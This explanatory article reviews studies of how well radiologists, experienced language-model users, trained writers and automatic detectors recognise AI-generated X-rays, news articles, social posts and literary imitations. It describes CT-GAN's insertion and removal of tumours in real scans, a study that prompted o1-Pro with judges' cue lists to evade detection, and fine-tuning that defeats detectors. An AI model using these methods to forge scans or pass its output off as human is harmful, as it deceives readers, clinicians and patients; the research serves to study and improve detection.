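Reading an image for disease is a different skill from judging where it came from. Radiologists learn to find signs of illness in images they can assume are real. A convincing fake reproduces those signs, so a skilled reader will see the pneumonia that the generator was prompted to produce. Diagnostic skill doesn't protect radiologists from being fooled, and may even make the fake more effective.

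Specialist knowledge helped somewhat. Musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones and joints, were significantly more accurate than their colleagues. They may have known better what real bone looks like, which would have helped because the ChatGPT set included spines and limbs and the flaw readers named most often was in the bones.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a larger study with similar results, in which Cronshaw and Williams showed 182 radiologists 20 generated and 10 real images from several kinds of scan. The radiologists recognised 75% of the fakes and 83% of the real images. Experience again made no difference, but specialists in the relevant field did slightly better (81% against 77%).

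Radiologists also look at an image differently when they are judging its origin. In *GazeVaLM*, Wong, Tliba and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 16 radiologists who saw the same 60 chest X-rays twice, about ten days apart. Half of the X-rays were fakes generated by RoentGen. The first time, the radiologists made diagnoses without knowing about the fakes, spending an average of 26.5 seconds on each image. The second time, they judged whether each image was real, spent an average of 8.9 seconds, and were right 80% of the time.

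The radiologists' pupils were smaller when they looked at fakes than at real X-rays, even during the first task. Wong and colleagues treat this as an unconscious sign that they perceive the two kinds of image differently. However, pupils also shrink in brighter light, so the fakes may simply have been brighter.

General-purpose AI models were not a dependable substitute for radiologists. Tordjman's team gave four of them the same sorting task. On the ChatGPT images, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. The two best models came from OpenAI, whose model had made the fakes. On the RoentGen set, GPT-4o's score fell to about 76%. In the eye-tracking study, six general-purpose models scored between 50% and 72%, all below the radiologists.

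### Tumours added to scans and removed from them

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) shows how much harm a fake scan can do when nobody is looking for one. In the experiment, a program altered real CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images of the body. It added lung tumours to some scans and removed them from others by redrawing a small block of tissue to match its surroundings.

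Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They then learned about the tampering and looked for it in another 20 scans, half of them altered.

| | Tampering succeeded, no warning | Tampering succeeded, after warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours added | 99% | 70% |
| Tumours removed | 96% | 90% |

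These rates come from the paper's detailed results. Its introduction gives somewhat different ones, with 60% of added tumours and 87% of removals still fooling the radiologists after the warning. In both sets of figures, the warning helped more with added tumours. A suspicious radiologist can inspect an added tumour, but a removal leaves only ordinary-looking tissue.

Before the warning, the radiologists judged that a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some visual noise where the program had removed a tumour. Mirsky and colleagues suggest inattentional blindness as an explanation, the tendency to miss something obvious while concentrating on another task.

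The radiologists could recognise a bad forgery. When the researchers pasted tumours into ten scans by a cruder method and told one radiologist to look for tampering, the radiologist caught all ten but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. After being warned about the better forgeries, the radiologists raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues think radiologists this unsure might not report their suspicions.

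### Visual cues and newer generators

Tordjman describes fake X-rays as often looking "too perfect". According to Hall, readers most often named these cues:

- overly smooth bones whose outer layer had the same thickness throughout (47% of cases)
- uniform grain or noise (35%)
- slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%)

The researchers also list very symmetrical lungs, unnaturally straight spines, overly regular blood vessels and clean fracture lines that often cross only one side of the bone. Rheumatology Republic adds that some hand X-rays lacked the shadow of the nail bed.

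A better generator could remove all of these cues. Grain and tissue texture are surface features of the image, and a generator could learn to draw more varied spines and lungs. The fractures are the closest to anatomical errors, but some real fractures also cross only one side of a bone. Tordjman's team accepts that model updates may remove the flaws it found.

There is already evidence that some generation methods leave fewer clues. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested four radiologists on 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 fakes from two newer generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Each generator made half of its fakes from a written description alone and half from a description plus a real X-ray of a healthy person. The radiologists wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real images, which gives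 the following sensitivities:

| Generator and starting point | Fakes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Google, description only | 64% | 1.78 |
| OpenAI, description only | 49% | 1.40 |
| Google, with a real X-ray | 38% | 1.12 |
| OpenAI, with a real X-ray | 30% | 0.91 |

The radiologists' sensitivity was lower for both generators when the fakes were made from a real X-ray. Wang and colleagues suggest that these fakes keep the patient's anatomy and the image's natural texture, where Tordjman's readers had found most of their clues. The radiologists also agreed less with one another about these fakes (a kappa of 0.13, against 0.31 for those made from descriptions alone).

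Wang's radiologists identified only 45% of all the fakes, far below the roughly 80% implied by Tordjman's figures. Most of that gap probably reflects caution about calling an image fake. The overall d′ in Wang's study was about 1.3, close to the value of about 1.4 implied by Tordjman's figures, but Wang's radiologists were much more inclined to answer "real", even though 80% of the images were fake. They had not been told that proportion.

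The radiologists did much better when they could compare images. Wang and colleagues took the fakes that each radiologist had missed, using only those made from real X-rays, and showed each one beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake in 79% of pairs for OpenAI's generator and 84% for Google's. Part of the improvement comes from the paired format, which removes any bias towards answering "real". A hospital would rarely have a matching real image for comparison.

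The generator also affects how well doctors can spot other kinds of fake medical images. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists easily recognised fakes from CycleGAN, an older kind of generator that left visible flaws, but struggled with those from diffusion models. More senior doctors did no better than trainees.

### Proposed remedies

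Tordjman's team recommends training radiologists, adding invisible watermarks, and attaching a cryptographic signature when a technologist takes the image. heise online's *Radiologists & AI often fail to detect manipulated X-ray images* also lists provenance records and independent automatic detectors among the proposals. The team tested none of these measures in the study, but it has published a set of real and fake X-rays with quizzes for training.

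Limited evidence suggests that practice helps experts recognise synthetic medical images. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists did no better than guessing on synthetic heart images, but their average score rose by about 20% on a second attempt. That result does not show whether they would recognise images from a different generator.

Hospitals have been slow to adopt digital signatures, which Mirsky and colleagues recommended in 2019 as the best way to detect tampering. They noted that the standard file format for medical images already supported signatures, but they had not seen any hospital imaging system use them.

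Automatic detectors have had more testing. The detector company AI or Not reports that its product caught every fake in the study's public collection, all of which came from GPT-4o. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) gave their own detector a harder test, using fake chest X-rays from a generator that was absent from its training data. It flagged 4,677 of the 5,000 fakes (94%) but only 110 of 2,297 real X-rays (5%).

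The detector's performance depended on where the images came from and how they were compressed. Compressing the files as JPEGs cut its AUROC from 0.987 to 0.841. When Shahriyar and colleagues applied the same threshold to real X-rays from another collection, the detector wrongly flagged 568 of 957 (59%) as synthetic. A hospital that installed it without recalibrating it on its own X-rays could have most of its real images flagged too.

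## Frequent users of language models and AI-written articles

Unlike radiologists, who know real X-rays well but seldom see fake ones, people who write with language models see machine-made text all the time and know where it came from. Russell and colleagues, who found that readers without this experience do badly, also tested five frequent users on 300 articles. To see what happens when the generator adapts, the researchers told it to avoid the cues the judges had written down.

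### Choosing the judges and the articles

The researchers took 150 short non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the Associated Press, *National Geographic* and *The New York Times*. They gave a language model each article's title, subtitle, publication and approximate length, and had it write an article from these details. They divided the 300 articles into five sets of 60, half human and half AI, and used a different model or method for the AI half of each set. The judges saw the articles in random order, without titles, and did not know that they came in pairs. For each article, they gave a verdict and a confidence rating, highlighted the passages that influenced them, and explained their decision in a paragraph.

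Five people judged the first set, written by GPT-4o. Four of them did hardly better than guessing. The fifth, a freelance editor who used language models every day, got 58 of the 60 articles right. To find more people like the editor, the researchers recruited ten who often used language models and had worked as editors or writers, and tested them on five articles that most of the original judges had got wrong. Five of the ten passed. Four of those went on to score at least 90% on the full set and joined the editor on the panel.

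Six of the ten recruits failed the selection even though they frequently used language models for writing, the experience that Russell and colleagues say makes a good judge. The five screening articles were unusually hard, so some of the six might have done well on ordinary ones. Even so, the results are better evidence of how well a carefully chosen frequent user can do than of how well the average one does. The panel's scores on the GPT-4o set also overstate its skill, because the researchers used that set to pick its members, while the other four sets were new to everybody.

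The inexperienced judges noticed features of the text but misread them. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the experienced judges knew which words the models overuse. They expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true. They also treated a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to mistake many human authors for machines. The d′ calculated from the group averages was about 0.1 for the inexperienced judges and 3.2 for the experienced ones. One of the inexperienced judges used language models daily, though not for writing.

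Feedback may explain why experience using models for writing is so useful. An editor who asks a model for a draft knows that a machine wrote it, and learns a little about machine prose each time. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and tried to pick out the AI-written one. Those who learned after each pair whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. They had started with wrong ideas about how stiff and how readable AI text is. Russell's judges received no feedback during their study, but the experienced ones had presumably had plenty at work.

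### Results on five sets of articles

These are the hit rates on each set in per cent, with false alarm rates in brackets:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five judges | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Judge 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| Judge 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
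| Judge 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| Judge 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Judge 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Pangram, version for humanised text | 100 (0) | 100 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (10) |
| GPTZero | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) | 77 (0) | 47 (3) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 (0) | 97 (3) | 57 (3) | 87 (0) | 23 (3) |
| Binoculars | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 60 (7) | 73 (0) | 7 (0) |
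| RADAR | 67 (0) | 0 (0) | 10 (3) | 0 (3) | 0 (3) |

The panel's majority verdict was wrong about one article in 300.

The second set of articles, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested whether the judges had only learned the habits of OpenAI's models. Four of the five had never used Claude, and three of those four still caught at least 97% of its articles. Judge 2 missed a fifth of the AI articles and wrongly flagged nearly a third of the human ones. This judge relied heavily on vocabulary and did not know which words Claude overuses.

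For the third set, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles one sentence at a time. This made the open-source detectors less accurate but had little effect on the judges. Paraphrasing seems to have added cues. The judges mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations of the paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for the originals, probably because the model added more of the words it often uses when it rewrote the sentences.

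While the study was under way, OpenAI released o1-Pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers. None of the judges had seen writing from a model of this kind. Their average confidence fell from 4.48 on the previous set to 4.21, and they looked harder for signs of a human author. Several pointed out that reporters repeatedly write "says", while the models tend to use "notes" or "explains". Four of the five judges did about as well as before.

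The panel's one mistake came in this set, with an article about the search for a hidden planet. The three judges who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure found too little wrong with either to call the article AI-written. It also quoted real astronomers by name. GPT-4o and Claude tended to make up experts, and about two-thirds of their articles included someone called Emily or Sarah, but o1-Pro tended to use the names of real people.

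Only Pangram, a commercial detector, matched the panel. The version its makers had trained on humanised text (AI text altered to sound more human) caught 149 of the 150 AI articles, the same number as the panel, and wrongly flagged four human-written articles. GPTZero, also commercial, missed more than half of the humanised articles, and the three open-source detectors missed at least three-quarters of them.

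The panel accused none of the 150 human authors of using AI, but a test of that size cannot rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 2%. Even that rate would matter where AI-written articles are rare.

### The cues judges used

Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the panel's 1,500 explanations by the kinds of cue they mentioned. The counts include explanations for wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

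| Cue | Share of explanations | What judges associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", and lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Flawless grammar, with few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound like the article |
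| Clarity | 20% | Over-explaining and irrelevant detail |
| Formatting | 15% | Uniform headings and paragraphs of similar length |
| Conclusions | 13% | Tidy, optimistic summaries |
| Formality | 12% | Few contractions and little slang |
| Names and titles | 12% | Stock names, and the same title for every expert |

Tone, introductions, factual errors and choice of topic each came up in fewer than 10% of explanations.

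Vocabulary was the judges' most common cue and also a common source of false alarms. When they mistook a human-written article for an AI-written one, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial", which many people used before language models did.

Some of the other cues are harder for a program to measure. A program can easily check for listed words, but a judge who says a quotation sounds unnatural is comparing it with how people talk. Russell and colleagues suggest that human judges may have an advantage over detectors on these cues.

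### A generator told to avoid the cues

For the last set, the researchers paid each judge $45 to list the clues they looked for. They combined the lists into a guidebook, with sections on topics such as vocabulary, tone and conclusions, and gave it to o1-Pro with instructions to write articles that a reader who knew the guidebook would take for human work. They had tried several other approaches first, and settled on this one once it produced articles that could fool the study's first author.

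The panel's majority verdict was right on all 60 articles. The judges found the work harder, though, and gave the lowest possible confidence rating to 15% of the articles. Judge 1 still caught 90% of the AI-written articles, but wrongly flagged 23% of the human-written ones, up from 7%.

The guidebook weakened some cues without removing them. Judges mentioned vocabulary in 57% of their correct explanations for ordinary o1-Pro articles and in 42% for the humanised ones. In the humanised articles, they still found odd word choices, such as genes that are "honed", and a relentlessly positive tone. Names became more varied and often belonged to real people, but the articles still gave themselves away by attaching "Dr." or "Prof." to them far more often than journalists do.

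Judge 3 caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three sets, but only 17% of the o1-Pro articles and none of the humanised ones. The judge had come to depend on formality as a cue, and it stopped working. Judge 3 took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used them freely. The judge mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the Claude and paraphrased sets, but in 67% of those for o1-Pro and 83% of those for the humanised set.

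Most of that collapse came with an ordinary new model that nobody had tuned to fool the judges, before anyone had shown the generator the guidebook. Judge 3's false alarm rate would not have given any warning, because it stayed between 0% and 3% on the last four sets. On the humanised set, Judge 3 flagged only one of the 60 articles, and a person had written that one.

Judge 3's approach was probably riskier than the others' because it gave more weight to signs of human writing than to signs of AI. A model can add contractions when asked, but the signs of AI in its writing are harder to remove.

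People outside the laboratory have also used lists of cues to tell models what to avoid. beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells* quotes a report about a free tool that instructs a model to avoid 24 signs of AI writing. Wikipedia's editors had collected these signs to help them find such writing. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns editors that simply removing the signs could make detection harder.

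### Why the panel was sturdier than its members

Voting helps when judges make different mistakes. Suppose that five judges each have an 80% chance of being right about an article and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

so the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five rely on the same cue, they are right and wrong about the same articles, and the majority is right only 80% of the time, like any one of them. Voting does harm when judges are usually wrong. Five independent judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

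Judge 3 recognised none of the humanised articles, so a correct majority verdict required three of the other four judges to recognise each one. Given their individual hit rates, and assuming their mistakes were independent, this would have happened about 97% of the time. If a second judge had also recognised none, the expected figure would have fallen to between 73% and 84%, depending on the judge. If a third had, the majority would have missed every humanised article.

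The judges worked separately and tended to look at different things. Only Judge 1 noticed the stock names, while Judge 4 focused on an article's flow and how specific its details were, and Judge 5 on whether quotations sounded natural. These differences helped protect human authors, since Judge 1 wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles in the last set as AI-written, but a majority never agreed on any of them.

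The judges' mistakes were not fully independent, though. More than half of all explanations mentioned vocabulary, and the panel misjudged one article because the three judges who paid most attention to words and sentences found too few clues in it. Russell and colleagues propose teaching every judge the cues that the others use. That would probably make each judge more accurate, but it could also make their mistakes more alike and so reduce the benefit of hiring five of them.

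A panel is also slow and expensive. The judges read eight to twelve articles an hour, and the researchers paid an average of $2.82 per verdict, or about $14 for five verdicts on an article. That may be reasonable before accusing a student or a journalist of cheating, particularly since the judges also explain their reasons, but it is too much for checking forum posts.

### Newer models and other readers

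The study covers five judges, edited American journalism and models from 2024. Every AI article was written entirely by a model, so the results don't show how well the judges would recognise a human draft that a model had polished. The researchers changed the text only by prompting and paraphrasing, and did not train a model to write differently.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with models from 2025 or 2026. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, still relies on Russell's result as its evidence about readers who know AI well. The study does not establish whether those reviewers are recognising AI text or wrongly accusing human authors.

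The closest support comes from *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), in which 19 people judged texts from 16 datasets in nine languages. Their average accuracy was 87.6%, far above the near-chance results in most earlier work. The main differences they found were that human text was more concrete, more varied and more aware of cultural nuance. When the researchers described these differences to the generators, the gap narrowed in more than half of the cases but did not close. A version of the study was circulating in 2025, so its texts probably come from models about as old as Russell's.

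Accuracy was much lower in other recent studies, but their participants were not selected for experience with AI. In Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues' *TURING* (2026), 214 participants judged 500 texts in ten genres and were right about 59% of the time, while two automatic detectors reached 88%. In one experiment that Ramos reviewed, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell a model's answers to newspaper readers' mental health questions from an expert's.

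Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude that people cannot reliably recognise AI-written news. Their evidence is weak because about 98% of the items were machine-written, which left very few human texts for comparison, and the generators dated from 2024 or earlier. The paper also states that 1,054 participants each judged at least five items, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, but it reports 2,318.

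Automatic detection has changed much more since 2025 than the evidence about human detection. Russell's team also tested GPT-4o as a judge, giving it the guidebook. It caught all the AI articles in the first three sets, with false alarm rates from 10% to 17%, but only one of the 30 humanised articles. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the newest models need no guidebook. The team includes all three researchers from the earlier study and one from Pangram's maker. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram's current version. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none.

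No one has tested a human panel for false alarms on anything like that scale. The models can also explain their verdicts, which was one of the main reasons for preferring human judges in 2025. One of the models costs about $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with roughly $14,000 for a panel paid at Russell's rates. Detectors still have difficulty with style imitation. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that three commercial products missed up to one in five AI texts that copied a particular author's style. It is unknown whether experienced readers would do better on such texts from current models.

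### Fine-tuned social media posts

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, measured how fine-tuning, rather than prompting, affects people's ability to recognise AI-written posts. They generated posts about controversial subjects, such as Brexit and abortion, with ordinary GPT-4o and with a version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets about unrelated subjects. They wanted the model to sound like Twitter users and did not train it to escape detection. Each model they fine-tuned cost at most $26 to train.

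The judges were 250 crowd workers in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each judged 30 posts, about half real and the rest from one of the two versions. Two of the AI posts were attention checks containing giveaways such as "As an AI assistant". The researchers discarded the answers of 94 people who labelled at least one of these as human.

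The remaining participants were right 61.2% of the time with ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9% with the fine-tuned version, a statistically significant difference. Assuming they favoured neither answer, their d′ fell from about 0.57 to 0.20.

Participants said they expected AI posts to be formal, grammatical and generic, with too many emojis and hashtags. Those expectations helped them spot posts by ordinary GPT-4o, which used far more emojis than people do. The fine-tuned version used about as many emojis as people and fewer hashtags, so anyone who took hashtags as a sign of AI was more likely to suspect a human's post than the model's.

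Fine-tuning hurt the detectors more. GPTZero's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, no better than guessing. A classifier that Dawkins and colleagues trained separately on each version's output fell from 99.9% to 71.6%. It still did better than the human judges, but it was trained on output from the same model it was tested on, and someone running a covert campaign would keep that model private.

These participants were not experts, and their accuracy was already low, so it had little room to fall. The drop of seven percentage points is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would reduce the accuracy of the editors on Russell's panel, whom nobody has tested on such text. The human tweets also averaged about 140 characters, which leaves no room for the quotations, conclusions and paragraph structure that helped the panel recognise a full article.

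## Trained writers and AI imitations of literary authors

Fine-tuning can also change how experts judge the quality of AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate well-known literary authors, then asked readers to choose between the imitations without knowing which were AI-generated. Readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human imitations when the models were only prompted, but preferred the AI imitations when a model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works. Quality has no ground truth, so the reversal alone doesn't show whether the readers' judgement failed or the writing got better.

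### What the readers compared

Almost all of the 28 writers were students or graduates of Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing at American universities such as Iowa, Michigan and Columbia. Some have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers.

Doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the researchers described what happens in a real passage. The writers and the models received this description, 20 samples of the author's work and notes on the author's style, and wrote their own version of the passage in up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 human excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one excerpt per author, and the researchers paired every human excerpt with one of these.

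The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to produce the passage from the description. The training data did not include the passage that the writers had imitated. Each tuned model wrote one excerpt, GPT-4o fixed its grammar and awkward phrasing, and the researchers paired it with all three human excerpts for that author.

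The models therefore competed only with other imitators, not with the famous authors. The introduction to Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, an interview with two novelists about the research, wrongly says that students preferred the imitations to "the writers themselves".

Readers compared pairs of imitations on quality and style. For quality, they chose the better written one. For style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation closer to it. The 28 writers served as the trained readers, though none judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated people, recruited online, served as general readers. For each question, three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged every pair.

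### Odds ratios and the reversal

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. If readers chose the AI excerpt in a share p of their verdicts, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

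An odds ratio above 1 means readers preferred the AI excerpts, and one below 1 means they preferred the human writers' excerpts. Because a vote for one excerpt is also a vote against the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes preferences look larger than they are. For example, an odds ratio of 8.16 means readers chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, which is 2.9 times as often as the human one, rather than eight times.

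| | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: AI chosen | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Fine-tuning: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The percentages for prompting are averages across three models with quite different results. On quality, trained readers chose excerpts from GPT-4o and Gemini 19% of the time but Claude's 43% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, so the fairest comparison is between its prompted and fine-tuned versions. With fine-tuning, the rate at which trained readers chose its excerpts rose from 19% to 58% on quality and from 32% to 74% on style. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may match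 these writers without fine-tuning.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, reports different percentages. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures are consistent with counting the majority verdict on each pair, which would exaggerate how consistently individual readers held each preference.

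The trained readers' preference for the tuned model on quality is less certain than the published 95% confidence interval of 52% to 64% suggests, because the interval accounts only for differences between readers. All 270 verdicts concern the same 30 AI excerpts, and readers of the same pair usually agreed, so another 30 excerpts might have produced an even split. The safer conclusion is that fine-tuning eliminated a large human lead. The tuned models also had more material than the writers. They learned from each author's complete works, while the researchers gave the writers only 20 samples, and the writers had won when the material was equal.

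General readers preferred the AI excerpts on quality even before any fine-tuning, although they hardly agreed with one another (kappa of about 0.1). Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

The study's sample of general readers grew greatly between versions, while the number of trained readers and of their verdicts stayed the same. An early version had 131 general readers, five for each pair, and found no significant difference between the two groups' preferences after fine-tuning. In the latest version, general readers favour the tuned models significantly more than trained readers do, on both questions. Adding participants after seeing the results can produce false positives. This can't explain preferences as strong as the general readers', but the gap between the groups on style is smaller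 and less certain.

When the researchers pooled all readers' verdicts, seven-eighths of which came from the general group, the tuned models' excerpts won on style for 29 of the 30 authors. The exception was Tony Tulathimutte, for whom only 18% of verdicts favoured the AI version. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon suggests that this is because Tulathimutte has written few books for a model to learn from, and because the fiction's transgressive humour and sharp changes of tone are hard to copy. The second reason seems more likely, since the amount of training text made no detectable difference across the 30 authors.

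### The loss of AI habits

Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, 3% of the tuned ones (one of 30), and none of the human excerpts. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the tuned ones.

The change is easy to see in the imitations of a Han Kang passage about a woman giving birth alone in winter. Claude, working from the prompt, compared her pain to continents tearing apart and the cold floor to rising water. The fine-tuned model had her fill the biggest rice bowl with water and put it on the gas to boil.

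Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author, while the MFA writers would charge about $25,000 for that much text. The $81 doesn't cover the human work of turning raw excerpts into a book.

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the reversal by removing recognisable AI habits. They base this on a mediation analysis, which estimated how much measurable features of the text explain the link between an excerpt's Pangram score and the trained readers' choices. In the prompted set, the odds that a trained reader would prefer an excerpt on quality fell by a factor of about 7.5 from the lowest Pangram score to the highest. The most important feature was cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to stock phrases. It accounted for 16.4% of the link, and three features together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning,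 cliché density accounted for only 1.3%, which was not significantly different from zero.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Pangram scored most human excerpts at 0 and most prompted AI excerpts at 1, so its score mostly indicated whether a human or an AI had written the text. The link between the score and readers' choices therefore mostly restates their preference for the human excerpts, and three-quarters of that link remains unexplained. After fine-tuning, almost every excerpt had a low score, which left very little variation to analyse. Clichés probably contributed to the trained readers' dislike of prompted text, but the analysis can't show that removing them caused the reversal.

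### Whether the changed preference was an error

The trained readers may have been judging quality by signs of machine authorship. People who know the habits of AI prose can often recognise it, as Russell's panel did, and a writer who dislikes machine-made fiction may mark it down for that reason alone. The trained readers' verdicts on style and quality had a correlation of 0.64 for prompted text, but only 0.39 after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that readers had noticed AI habits in the style and lowered their opinion of the quality too. Some of the writers later said they were no longer sure they could recognise AI writing. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning hid the signs without improving the prose, and the readers' earlier verdicts were never a very good measure of quality.

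This account does not easily explain why the trained readers' agreement on quality rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 after the signs had gone. If they had relied mainly on those signs, they should have disagreed more without them and split about evenly. They must have shared some other standard, though it could still have been a misleading one, such as a taste for any strong narrative voice.

The other possibility is that the prose improved and the readers reported it correctly. Stock metaphors and over-explained emotions are signs of AI, but a writing teacher would also mark them as faults in a student's story. Removing them makes the story both better and harder to recognise as AI. Because cliché density reflects both quality and recognisability, the mediation analysis cannot settle which explanation is right.

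The readers' written reasons mostly concern the prose. In one case, three trained readers compared an MFA writer's imitation of Tulathimutte with a version by GPT-4o working from a prompt. All three preferred the human version and criticised GPT-4o's laboured similes and an ending that explained the story. When the same human excerpt was compared with the fine-tuned model's version, all three verdicts favoured the model's version for its humour and distinctive voice.

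These reasons are limited as evidence, because people can find reasons for a choice they made on other grounds. One reader had praised the human excerpt for its clipped, unemotional sentences, but a reader who compared the same excerpt with the livelier tuned version found it distant. This may just be how comparison works, but it shows that whether a quality counts in a text's favour can depend on what the text is paired with.

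Some of the improvement might also have come from the models repeating sentences from the original authors' books. IISc's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, an account of a talk by Chakrabarty at the Indian Institute of Science, reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce 70–80% of some books. In the experiment, the researchers checked each excerpt for copying from the original passage and generated a new one when they found any. Phrases from elsewhere in an author's books made up at most about 10% of an excerpt, and for five authors there were none. Excerpts with more copied phrases also didn't tend to do better. The excerpt imitating Kazuo Ishiguro had the largest share of them, yet readers split almost evenly on its quality, while the one imitating Marilynne Robinson had almost none and won 92% of the verdicts. The models may still have borrowed ideas and images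 that a search for matching phrases would miss.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the prose did improve, at least in passages of a few hundred words. The readers gave different verdicts on different AI texts, as competent judges should if the new texts are better. Their new preference would be an error only if they would withdraw it, by their own standards, after reading more carefully.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI text. Many lost confidence in their taste, and some began to place the value of writing in the author's process and intention rather than in the finished text. On that view, a blind comparison leaves out part of what makes writing good. Whether fine-tuning improves the prose or only disguises it, a magazine editor can no longer keep out AI submissions by rejecting weak writing. Developers who train models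 on human ratings have a related problem, because they can't tell from a higher rating why the raters gave it.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The weaknesses of AI prose would be more apparent in longer works. In the Literary Hub interview, the novelist Vauhini Vara objects to treating style as separable from plot, character and a narrator's way of seeing the world. Her friend Karan Mahajan, also a novelist, thinks readers may care less about style than authors do, and might choose a book with a better plot and a less distinctive voice. On either view, a 450-word excerpt is a poor substitute for a novel.

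Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the short format by arguing that it isolates the voice and quality a writer has to sustain in any longer work. Dhillon told the University of Michigan School of Information that he expects the imitation of style to carry over to books, but that keeping plot and character consistent will be harder. The team is now studying long-form prose. A failure at that length would not necessarily mean the prose was poor, because a model could write excellent paragraphs and still fail to keep the plot consistent.

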